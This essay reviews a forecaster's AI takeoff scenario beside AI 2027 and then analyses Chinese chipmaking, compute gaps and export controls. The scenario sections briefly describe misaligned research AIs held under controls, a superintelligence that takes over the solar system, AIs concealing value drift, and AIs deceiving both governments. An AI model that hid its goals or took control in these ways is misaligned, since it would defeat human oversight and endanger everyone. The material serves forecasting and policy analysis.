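In early 2030, AI coders are still like an unlimited supply of interns. They speed up research at AI companies by about 40 percent but struggle with long, complex tasks because the companies have no cheap way to grade such work. Progress speeds up in the following years, and in January 2033 AI takes over all coding at the companies. Dean advises other scenario writers who want two branches to use their 30th and 70th percentile takeoff speeds. By that rule, his own branches would be moderately fast and moderately slow, and takeoff could still be faster or slower than either.

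In the fast branch, the leading American company has 400 million H100-equivalents and moves a quarter of them to running its new model on research. A month later the model is as good at choosing experiments as the best humans. Chinese spies can copy the code, but China can't quickly repeat the training run, which took more than six months and used huge amounts of user data. To steal the weights, the spies would have to wait until the company releases the model and runs it in less secure data centers abroad.

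The company knows the AIs doing its research are misaligned and keeps them under tight controls. They still make a breakthrough, developing "brain-like" algorithms that learn from about a thousandth of the data. The company's leaders spend two months working out how to make the next model love humans. They start training it in July, partly because they fear competitors have the same algorithms, and it is superintelligent by the end of the summer.

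The new AI does love humans for a while, the way a child loves toys. Then it loses interest and spreads through space, and a century or so later it converts the solar system, including Earth, into machinery for satisfying its other goals. In a footnote, Daniel Kokotajlo doubts the comparison with a child. He suggests that AIs that learn as efficiently as humans may also have values as unstable as humans do. After the equivalent of a century of their own history, they might want something quite different, and they might foresee this and decide not to tell anyone.

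This branch goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about eight months, compared with nine in *AI 2027*, and ends similarly. China has gained EUV machines and a huge robot industry in the six extra years, but those eight months are too short for either to affect the result.

### The slow branch: China pulls ahead

In this scenario, the breakthrough of early 2033 is AI that learns on the job. Every deployed copy can pass on what it learns, so progress depends on how many copies are at work and how varied their work is. China hears of the method through its spies, and within months several companies in both countries invent it independently. The two governments hold a summit in late 2033 and agree to keep humans in control of military AI and to ban some uses of AI in biology and chemistry. Both cheat, and each knows from its spies that the other is cheating.

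By early 2034 China leads in chip production, but Dean's figures for the size of the lead are inconsistent. China started at half the Western level in 2031, and its quality-adjusted output has since grown eightfold while the West's has grown fourfold, which brings China only to parity. But in Dean's scenario Chinese companies also pay $500 per H100-equivalent, a fifth of the American price, while the United States spends two to three times as much on chips as China does. Those numbers imply that China gets about twice as much new compute.

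In late 2034 the United States expects to lose and becomes less careful about hiding its sabotage. It spends months attacking Chinese AI companies and placing backdoors in their data centers before China finds many of the backdoors. China retaliates through its larger spy network and blockades Taiwan. The blockade cuts the flow of new chips to the United States by 40 percent, and would have cut it further if American companies hadn't already moved much of their production home. Both countries lose time, but China fully automates AI research first.

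China's AIs are superintelligent at AI research by April 2035 and spend about half their effort over the next two months on alignment. They still use the same basic kind of neural network as in the 2020s, so a decade of safety research still applies. In June China trains a cheap general superintelligence. The United States, which is four months behind, attacks data centers from inside China with smuggled drones and robots, but does too little damage to stop the training run.

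China's leaders then give the superintelligence control of nearly a billion robots, and its industrial output starts doubling every month. It sabotages American training runs, and Washington threatens open strikes. When the superintelligence builds air defenses that can stop nuclear missiles, the United States surrenders. China turns Earth into a museum, lets other countries keep their land, and takes 90 percent of the reachable galaxies (95 percent in Dean's summary), leaving the rest to everyone else.

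### The slow branch beside *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's race ending and the slow branch both involve the US and China and include many of the same actions, but the two countries' roles are largely reversed.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Slow branch |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | United States, by two to three months | China, by four months at superintelligence |
| Chips | US companies have 70 percent of world compute, China 10 | China leads in new production |
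| Theft | China steals one model's weights | Chinese spies pass on algorithms |
| Sabotage | US attacks DeepCent in retaliation | US escalates because it is falling behind |
| Taiwan | Military moves, no blockade | Chinese blockade |
| Who fears decline | China | United States |
| Talks | US refuses a pause | Both sides sign limits and break them |
| How it ends | AIs deceive both governments and kill almost everyone | US surrenders to a government that controls its AI |

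The United States, rather than China, therefore has the motive for preventive war, and it has far more ways to act on that motive than China does in *AI 2027*. Beijing's hawks in *AI 2027* want to move against Taiwan to take away America's advantage in chips, but in 2034 China already has that advantage, and the blockade is its response to an attack.

Stolen weights matter less when models keep learning from their users, since a copy immediately starts to fall behind the original. Dean, commenting online as romeo, explained that he and his co-authors had considered having China steal a later model in *AI 2027* as well. They decided that even there China would gain too little, because it was only two to three months behind and OpenBrain could quickly make another theft much harder.

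In the same comment, Dean wrote that *AI 2027* assumed that sabotage by the two sides would roughly cancel out, and that the authors were unsure of this. The slow branch is more sensitive to the assumption because its outcome depends on China's four-month lead after about a year of mutual sabotage. If extra American sabotage slowed China by 40 percent, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, ten months of it would wipe out the lead.

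The branch is also faster than its name suggests. Two and a half years pass between automated coding and superintelligence, but most of that time passes before AI can do all the work of AI research. From then on, China needs well under a year to reach superintelligence, so four months are enough to decide the outcome.

### Dean's caveats

Dean wrote the scenario over three Sundays to encourage others to publish quick scenarios, and calls its endings "particularly open ended and weak". The lithography dates were his median guesses at the time, but conversations with experts persuaded him that they were too early. He now thinks there is a roughly 70 percent chance that China will take longer than that.

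Dean says that both endings follow from the speed of takeoff, and he denies that they imply China is better at controlling AI. The United States starts with more compute, so it tends to win a fast takeoff, which leaves little time to make the AI safe. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up and gives everyone more time for safety research. Dean's risk estimates fit this explanation. In another comment, he put the chance of doom at 40 percent if the leading company decides how much of its lead to use for safety, as in the fast branch, and at 35 percent if one country sabotages the other to buy time, which is roughly the situation in the slow branch.

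Dean thinks a victorious China would most likely be generous, though he stresses that the reality could be much worse, and Kokotajlo is "quite worried about much worse outcomes". Dean is optimistic because he thinks a much worse ending would probably require leaders who value suffering for its own sake. But a government with no rivals left could also imprison or impoverish its opponents out of fear or indifference.

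### Would the United States have to surrender?

The most serious objection came from a reader who thought that *A 2032 Takeoff Story* gave China's industrial lead too much weight. In the story, the United States gives up when it sees that China can shoot down its missiles. The reader argued that a country could instead hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container and dock it near Beijing. America's AIs would still be superhuman, though behind China's, so they could design other cheap and very destructive weapons, such as targeted bioweapons. A desperate government could also threaten to release a misaligned superintelligence. China would need to defend against all of these at once to be safe from retaliation.

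The reader therefore expected a standoff, in which each country leaves the other alone in its own sphere and the United States gains time to finish its own superintelligence. The precedent is 1994, when the United States was vastly stronger than North Korea but did not attack its nuclear facilities, because North Korean artillery could have destroyed Seoul. By the time Seoul was mostly safe from the artillery, North Korea had nuclear weapons.

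Dean's own plot supports this objection. A few months before the surrender, American agents attack data centers in China with smuggled drones and military robots, and a country that can do that can probably smuggle in a warhead. The best reply is that North Korea had its artillery in place before the crisis, while the United States would have to prepare its new weapons in a few months, with a superintelligence already breaking into its computers. But the United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and would have had years of warning that China was catching up. The surrender is the least plausible step in the slow branch. Without it, China might still take most of the resources in space, but it could not dictate terms to Washington.

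Another reader questioned the fork, arguing that the enormous revenues Dean expects before 2033 would be easier to explain if AI were already learning on the job to some extent and gradually getting better at it. In that case, there might be no breakthrough in 2033 for governments to notice and hold a summit about, and humans could lose control without a clear moment of crisis.

### What 2026 has already changed

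The coding dates have proved least accurate. Dean expected AI to speed up research at AI companies by 40 percent in early 2030. The AI Futures Project's estimate for November 2026 was already about 70 percent. It now considers automated AI research likely in 2027, about six years earlier than in the fast branch and seven years earlier than in the slow one.

American chip policy has also changed. In the story, Chinese companies struggle through 2026 with domestic chips alone, and their trouble leads to the tripled subsidies. In January 2026, the United States approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under strict conditions, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. MERICS notes that the chips could relieve China's short-term shortage. If Beijing lets its companies buy enough of them, the shock that begins Dean's plot will be milder.

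China has made real progress on lithography but is behind the story's schedule. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a state-owned company, Aishengna, planned to build about five advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The next day, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* compares these numbers with the roughly 130 such machines ASML deploys in a typical year, and adds that many critical parts still come from Japan. Aishengna has also absorbed engineers from the two main Chinese lithography companies, so the programs that are rivals in Dean's story are partly merging in reality.

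Twenty machines in 2027 would fall short of the reliable mass production that Dean describes for that year. Analysts at the bank UBS, cited in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), expect high-volume production between 2028 and 2031 and think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. They put China's current abilities about level with ASML's in 2004, or 22 years behind, whereas Dean expected China to be 13 years behind by 2027.

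Dean's own organization now expects an even longer wait for DUV. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, uses ASML's history to set starting estimates of the mid-2030s for DUV machines that can mass-produce 7-nanometer chips and the late 2030s for EUV. It also gives a reason to doubt that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus support Dean's dates, as they seemed to when he checked. A single prototype might be enough to settle the site's EUV question, many years before the strategically important machines arrive.

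China is ahead of the scenario in one respect. In the scenario, China has promising EUV prototypes in 2029, but it actually completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That machine has produced light but no chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

In the slow branch, China takes the lead in chip production three years after it masters EUV. If it masters EUV in the late 2030s and again needs three years, it will take the lead in about 2040 or later. If AI companies automate coding in 2033 or sooner, even a takeoff as slow as Dean's would then end before China took the lead.

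## When Chinese chipmaking could close the compute gap

In Dean's slow branch, China wins because it eventually makes more AI compute each year than the West. How soon that could happen depends on how far behind China is now and how much faster its output can grow than the West's.

In *Why America Wins* (2025), the AI Futures Project replied to readers who thought *AI 2027* had underrated China. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent, and it expected little change through 2027. China still trails by only a few months in *AI 2027* because the American chips are split among many companies. In 2024 Google, probably the company with the most compute, had about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and China's DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China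 pools two-thirds of its chips in one national project, which then has 10 percent of world compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. That company therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, although the United States as a whole has five times as much as China.

The AI Futures Project thought China could not make enough of its own chips to change this by 2027. After that, its forecast depended on US enforcement of export controls. If enforcement was weak, China might make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, and the American lead might shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strong enforcement could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s. The project also conceded that if the intelligence explosion doesn't happen until the 2030s, China "will be in a strong position".

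### Newer estimates of who has the compute

The gap between the countries now looks more like sevenfold. In an October 2026 estimate based on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't show that China has lost ground since 2024.

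Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. If the rest of the estimate is right, that total was between 1.6 and 2.9 million.

If China had 10 percent of world compute and pooled two-thirds of it, its national project would have just under 7 percent of the world total. An estimate of 15 to 20 percent for the leading American project still seems reasonable, since Epoch AI found that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 14 percent each on average. The American project would then have two to three times as much compute as the Chinese one, a somewhat wider gap than in *Why America Wins*.

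*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025, but thought China could still match the largest American clusters, which then had about 100,000 chips. It expected China to lose that ability once a single frontier model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. So far, China's chips are not very concentrated. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

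### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the West makes *g* times as much AI compute per year as China. Each year Western output grows by a factor *w* and Chinese output by a factor *c*, so after *t* years the gap is *g* × (*w*/*c*)^*t*. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *t* gives the time to parity:

years to parity = ln(gap) / ln(Chinese growth factor / Western growth factor)

If the gap is twofold and each year Chinese output doubles while Western output grows 1.6-fold, China catches up in ln(2) / ln(1.25), or about 3 years. A fivefold gap takes about 7 years at the same rates. These times are very sensitive to the growth rates. If Chinese output grows 1.8-fold a year instead of doubling, the fivefold gap takes almost 14 years to close, and if Chinese output grows no faster than Western output, the gap never closes.

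The formula gives the date when China matches the West's yearly output. China would match the West's installed compute later, because the West would still have more chips from earlier years. The table below continues the twofold example, with China's output in year 0 set to 1. It assumes that each side's output had already been growing at its own constant rate for many years and that both sides have kept all their chips.

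| Year | China, yearly output | West, yearly output | China, installed | West, installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.2 | 16 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.1 | 32 | 35.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 21.0 | 64 | 55.9 |

China passes the West in yearly output just after year 3 and in installed compute between years 4 and 5. The delay is only a little over a year because, when output doubles annually, half the chips in use are less than a year old. Slower growth would lengthen the delay.

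Western output has been growing much faster than 1.6-fold. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant. As long as the 2.5-fold rate lasts, China has to more than double its output every year just to keep the gap from widening.

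The gap in output is also far larger than the gap in installed chips, since China imported or smuggled many of the chips it has. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia will make 23 million, 26 times as many. The formula gives these times to parity:

| Chinese growth factor divided by Western | Twofold gap | Fivefold gap | 26-fold gap |
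|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3 years | 7 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other producers on both sides. China also has Cambricon and several smaller designers, but Google's chips alone provide more computing power than all of Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, over twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

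### Prototypes, first production and volume production

News of a Chinese breakthrough may refer to a prototype, the first units that customers use, or volume production, and these can be many years apart. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration tools in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with its EUV machines until 2019. China's growth factor depends on volume production.

The press often blurs these stages. Aishengna's new machines are immersion DUV tools, which sharpen their light by passing it through a layer of water. The Information covered them under the headline *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, described a move toward "limited commercial deployment", which better describes a first batch of five machines.

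The dates below come mainly from Epoch AI's Huawei report and the AI Futures Project's lithography forecast. All dates after 2026 are plans or forecasts.

| Technology | Prototype | First production | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometer chips, made on imported machines | before 2022 | 2022 | under way |
| High-bandwidth memory | before 2025 | 2025–26 | 2027–28 |
| AI chips with stacked logic | phone chip in 2026 | 2030 | after 2030 |
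| Chinese immersion DUV machines | in testing by 2025 | 2026, for 28-nanometer chips | mid-2030s, for 7-nanometer chips |
| Chinese EUV machines | early 2025 | 2028 at the earliest, more likely 2030 | late 2030s |

### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Much of the 2025 output relied on foreign parts, so the increase doesn't directly measure growth in Chinese chipmaking. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, showed processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company.

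Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for its new Ascend 950 AI chip than it did for earlier ones. SMIC surprised experts in 2022 by making 7-nanometer chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, using multipatterning, which prints one fine layer through several coarser exposures. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. The next process, N+4, is only about 20 percent denser, and Huawei will probably first use it for AI chips in late 2028.

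SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of dies that work, so outsiders have to infer them. One clue is Huawei's switch from two 665-square-millimeter dies in the 910C to two of about 400 square millimeters in the 950. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives an example that assumes 70 percent of small phone dies work. At the same defect rate, 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies would work, 18 percent of 665-square-millimeter ones and 12 percent of the 800-square-millimeter dies that Nvidia's designs approach. Differences like these would give Huawei a reason to accept a smaller die. The AI Futures Project reports that SMIC has also tried to make 5-nanometer chips, apparently without reaching a viable yield.

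The smaller dies contribute to a large performance gap. On paper, the Ascend 950 does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. At the slightly higher precision Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents, the 950 is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap with Nvidia's best chip will widen to about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei's planned Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be its first chip to approach the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

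*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, followed by annual upgrades through 2029. But finishing a design sooner doesn't give Huawei more wafers or memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the company admitted, at the event where it announced the new schedule, that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

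Huawei's revenue figures give mixed evidence on its growth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a company forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion. This 1.6-fold growth is slower than the growth in the world market's compute, though revenue doesn't capture improvements in performance per dollar. *Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, claims that Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue rose 13.9-fold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. That would be more than threefold growth a year, but it would also mean that Huawei earned well over half of the $7.5 billion in a single quarter, so the two sources probably count different things.

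### Memory is the tightest limit

To get data fast enough, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory dies stacked beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips that year, of which only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 would use stockpiled or previously smuggled HBM, 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory that suits only some tasks.

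CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding fast from a small base. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. That is sixfold growth in one year and then less than twofold in each of the next two. (In September 2026 CXMT also announced mass production of its fifth-generation memory platform, but the new products are ordinary mobile memory.)

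Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, compared with almost 100 million for Nvidia. This assumes no smuggling and no chips with slower memory, so actual output should be higher. But even if smuggled HBM reached ten times the domestic supply, an implausible amount, Huawei would make only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Nvidia's output from all sources is about 200 times what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026, and about 100 times in 2028. Huawei therefore gains on Nvidia by a factor of 1.41 a year. If that rate continued after 2028, Huawei would take another 13 years to catch up, reaching parity in about 2041.

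By then, the bottleneck will have shifted from memory toward processors. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei's Chinese suppliers provide in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. To catch up, Huawei will therefore need better processors as well as more memory.

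### Progress in lithography

SMIC can make 7-nanometer chips today because China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Chinese-made DUV machines would let SMIC expand without relying on Dutch exports, and EUV machines would let it make denser chips in volume.

The AI Futures Project's lithography forecast applies ASML's history to China in two ways. The first compares how long each industry takes to develop. TSMC began 7-nanometer production in 2018, 30 years after the first DUV research tool. Adding 30 years to the 2002 founding of the toolmaker SMEE gives 2032 as the equivalent date for China, while counting from each side's first DUV product gives 2038. The second compares machines, treating China's 28-nanometer prototype of 2025 as equal to ASML's technology of 2007. That technology was 8 to 11 years from 7-nanometer production, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China.

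Estimates for Chinese EUV are 2038 to 2044 from comparing industries and 2037 to 2039 from comparing machines. The machine comparison gives those dates because the Chinese prototype Reuters revealed in December 2025 resembles the demonstration tools ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

These dates depend heavily on which ASML machine the Chinese machines match. The forecast expected China to have a machine like ASML's 2009 model in 2027. If the first five Aishengna machines are already that good, the same method puts 7-nanometer production slightly earlier, between 2032 and 2035. If UBS is right that China is only at ASML's 2004 level, the method puts it later, between 2037 and 2040. The factory trials should help settle this. DIGITIMES reported in July that the machines were being validated for 28-nanometer chips. If a chipmaker then orders many more, that would be better evidence than any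 announcement.

The EUV prototype is at a much earlier stage. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, some bought secondhand through intermediaries, so it is weak evidence that China can make the parts itself. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with a claimed Chinese content of 90 percent. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still unsolved. The light source is also only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components.

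Earlier Chinese target dates have looked too optimistic. CSIS relayed reports that Huawei aimed to produce 5-nanometer chips with EUV by 2026 and reach volume manufacturing by 2027, but the prototype had made no chips by August 2026.

### State money and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The third phase of the Big Fund, China's main national vehicle for semiconductor investment, aims to invest $48 billion, with lithography as an explicit target. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a newer National Venture Capital Guidance Fund of around $138 billion, though it covers AI and quantum computing as well as chips. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the 15th Five-Year Plan, also reports that some major banks are aiming for about 30 percent growth in loans to innovative companies.

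The plan sets China's priorities through 2030 and calls for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies." Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out in the forum that it gives no single headline target for chip performance or capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed up the research. She sees the plan as an effort to get more out of existing chips, for instance through a national network that sends work to underused data centers. That effort could make China's compute more useful, but it is far from putting two-thirds of that compute into one AGI project.

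For the period, a group of Chinese academics and industry executives proposed a secure domestic supply chain for 28-nanometer chips, stable production at 14 nanometers, and a trial line for 7-nanometer chips made entirely with Chinese equipment. The AI Futures Project takes this to imply commercial 7-nanometer DUV machines in the early 2030s, toward the early end of its own range. Although the group was advocating a national effort, it did not propose the 5-nanometer EUV production that Dean's story has by early 2031.

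### Why catching up could be slow

China's chipmakers are trying to catch up with competitors that are also improving. TSMC plans to start 1.6-nanometer production by 2028 and 1.4-nanometer production by 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's. Nvidia will probably begin stacking processor dies in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in its AI chips. These gains multiply, because Nvidia can put more transistors on each die, stack the dies and fit more stacks into a package.

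The West and its allies also have more money to invest. The three companies that supply Nvidia's HBM will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories through 2030. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC's was $8 billion in 2024. China's Big Fund is large for a government program, but the companies China is trying to catch have customers whose purchases fund each new generation of chips.

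ASML spent well over a decade on EUV before it paid off, with TSMC, Intel and Samsung investing in the company and testing its machines. Chinese toolmakers have had trouble finding customers who will do the same. Chinese chipmakers have preferred imported lithography tools because they waste fewer wafers, which has left Chinese toolmakers with little data from real factories. Chinese companies also make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that China's more advanced DUV machines need, and they have barely started on coatings for EUV. A Chinese-made machine that works only with Japanese chemicals would still leave China dependent on foreign suppliers.

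Software problems also mean that Chinese AI chips add less to China's real computing capacity than their specifications imply. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the Chinese tools for programming these chips bug-prone and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

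### Why it could be fast

Some evidence supports Dean's view that China can move faster than ASML did. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin droplets, and China can start with tin. Much of the research is public, and Chinese hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML. Former ASML employees have also brought knowledge that isn't written down, and people in China's EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without them.

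Hiring experienced engineers has helped Chinese chipmaking before. Liang Mong Song joined SMIC after working at TSMC and Samsung, and in less than a year raised its yield on 14-nanometer chips from 3 percent to 95 percent. One gifted engineer can't do the same for EUV, which depends on many more suppliers than a single factory process does. But Liang's work at SMIC shows that yields that are low today could improve within five years.

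Chinese demand for EUV machines could also be much larger than demand for ASML's was at the same stage. ASML's first EUV customers mostly made phone chips and bought tens of machines a year, while Chinese chipmakers trying to close the AI gap might want more than 100. That would give suppliers a strong reason to invest early. Powerful AI could speed up the engineering by simulating designs and choosing better experiments, though the United States would have the same help. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have entirely Chinese DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030.

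Huawei is also trying to work around EUV with a technique called LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of 5- to 7-nanometer logic to get the density of a more advanced process. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process this way by 2031. The first phone chip to use the technique, in 2026, was 54 percent denser than its predecessor. China is strong in chip packaging, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines it needs. Besi, the Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 percent in the first half of the year.

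Stacking is harder with the large dies used in AI chips than with phone dies. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, half of two-layer phone stacks would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei has until 2030 to improve yields, and it could use smaller dies.

Finally, growth in Western output may slow. Growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years would make output more than 9,000 times as large, and better chips can provide only part of that increase. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion, and that further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. If Western growth falls to 1.3-fold a year while China's output doubles every year, even a 26-fold gap closes in under eight years.

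One likely reason for AGI to arrive late is that investors tire of paying for ever more chips or can't find the power to run them. Western compute growth would then already be slow, while a Chinese government that wants its own chips for strategic reasons might keep spending. So if AGI still hasn't arrived by 2037, China is more likely to have caught up by then than it appears from today's growth rates.

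### A rough range of dates

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Chinese memory makers exceed analysts' expectations and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If it makes 15 million, and Nvidia's output grows 1.6-fold a year from about 100 million in 2028, Nvidia would make 17 times as much as Huawei in 2030. Huawei's output would have grown almost fourfold a year since 2028, and at that rate it would match Nvidia's in about 2033. But much of that growth comes from converting memory factories to HBM, which China can do only once. If Huawei's growth slows to twofold a year after 2030, parity would come in about 2043.

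Forecasts of installed compute also point to a date after 2035. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, that China's share of the world total, measured by the power the chips draw, will rise from 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. The United States would then have 69 percent, over four and a half times as much as China, and Europe and other countries would have the other 16 percent. At the growth rates in the first example, China would need another seven years to close the gap, until about 2038. But those rates are generous to China, because a rise from 11 to 15 percent in five years means that its compute grows only about 7 percent a year faster than the rest of the world's.

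Parity in yearly output before the mid-2030s would therefore require China to succeed at memory, yields and stacking almost at once, or the West to slow sharply. A date around 2040 fits the evidence better, and parity in installed compute would follow a year or more later. The AI Futures Project's older forecast, in which weak enforcement nearly eliminates the American lead by 2030, now looks far too early.

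A single Chinese project could catch up sooner. If China pools two-thirds of its compute and American companies keep theirs separate, the project would have to close a gap of two to three times instead of seven. At a gain of 25 percent a year, that would take four to five fewer years, so the project might match the leading American company in the second half of the 2030s. The United States could cancel this advantage by merging its own projects, as the President does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

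The "strong position" that the AI Futures Project conceded to China in the 2030s therefore depends on when in the decade AGI arrives. In 2031, China would probably still produce only a small fraction as much AI compute as the West. By 2039 it could be close to parity, and if the Chinese government expected to reach parity, it would have less reason to risk a war over Taiwan's chips in the meantime.

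## Export controls over a longer horizon

Export controls are one reason China may need until about 2040 to match the West's output of AI compute. These controls differ greatly in how soon they take effect and how long the effect lasts, so the date of AGI changes which are worth having. A ban on selling chips matters most if AGI arrives within a few years, while a ban on selling the machines that make chips matters mostly after 2030.

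### How soon each control takes effect

The United States restricts sales to China of finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chip design software and chipmaking machines. Since November 2026 it has also restricted foreign data centers that rent American chips to Chinese companies. Washington claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and uses this to regulate Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It relies heavily on the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching rules for chipmaking machines.

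In 2025, the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald estimated how long export controls take to affect Chinese AI models. A Chinese company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them, so a change in chip policy in 2025 would affect Chinese models around 2027. A change in the rules on chipmaking machines would begin to affect chip production in the late 2020s and models a year or two later, around 2030. The delay for controls on memory and design software probably falls in between.

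The record so far fits these estimates. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and Grunewald thinks the harm to SMIC was apparent by 2023. China's stockpile of foreign HBM delayed the harm from the memory restrictions of late 2024.

The table applies Grunewald's delays to rules that take effect at the start of 2027. The row for rented chips is an inference from the new American rule, which gives data centers 90 days to get a license.

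| Control | What happens in between | When Chinese models feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips abroad | Data centers drop Chinese customers | 2027 |
| AI chips | Companies go without new chips, then train smaller models | 2028 to mid-2029 |
| Memory and design software | Stockpiles run out and chip output suffers | about 2029 to 2031 |
| Chipmaking machines | Factories expand more slowly and make worse chips | about 2032 |

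Equipment controls, which take longer to work, also have longer-lasting effects. Suppose China's output of compute doubles every year. The chips it adds in 2027 would be half of its installed compute at the end of that year but less than 2 percent five years later, so a ban that kept them out would hardly matter by then. If worse chipmaking machines instead held growth to 1.8-fold a year, the effect would compound, and output would be 41 percent lower than otherwise after five years and 65 percent lower after ten.

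A chip ban could have lasting effects too, if AI speeds up its own development. Another chip policy specialist, replying to the same critic as Grunewald, argued that a compute lead of two or three years would produce better AI, which would then improve chip design, software and data center cooling.

### Would a distant AGI make the controls pointless?

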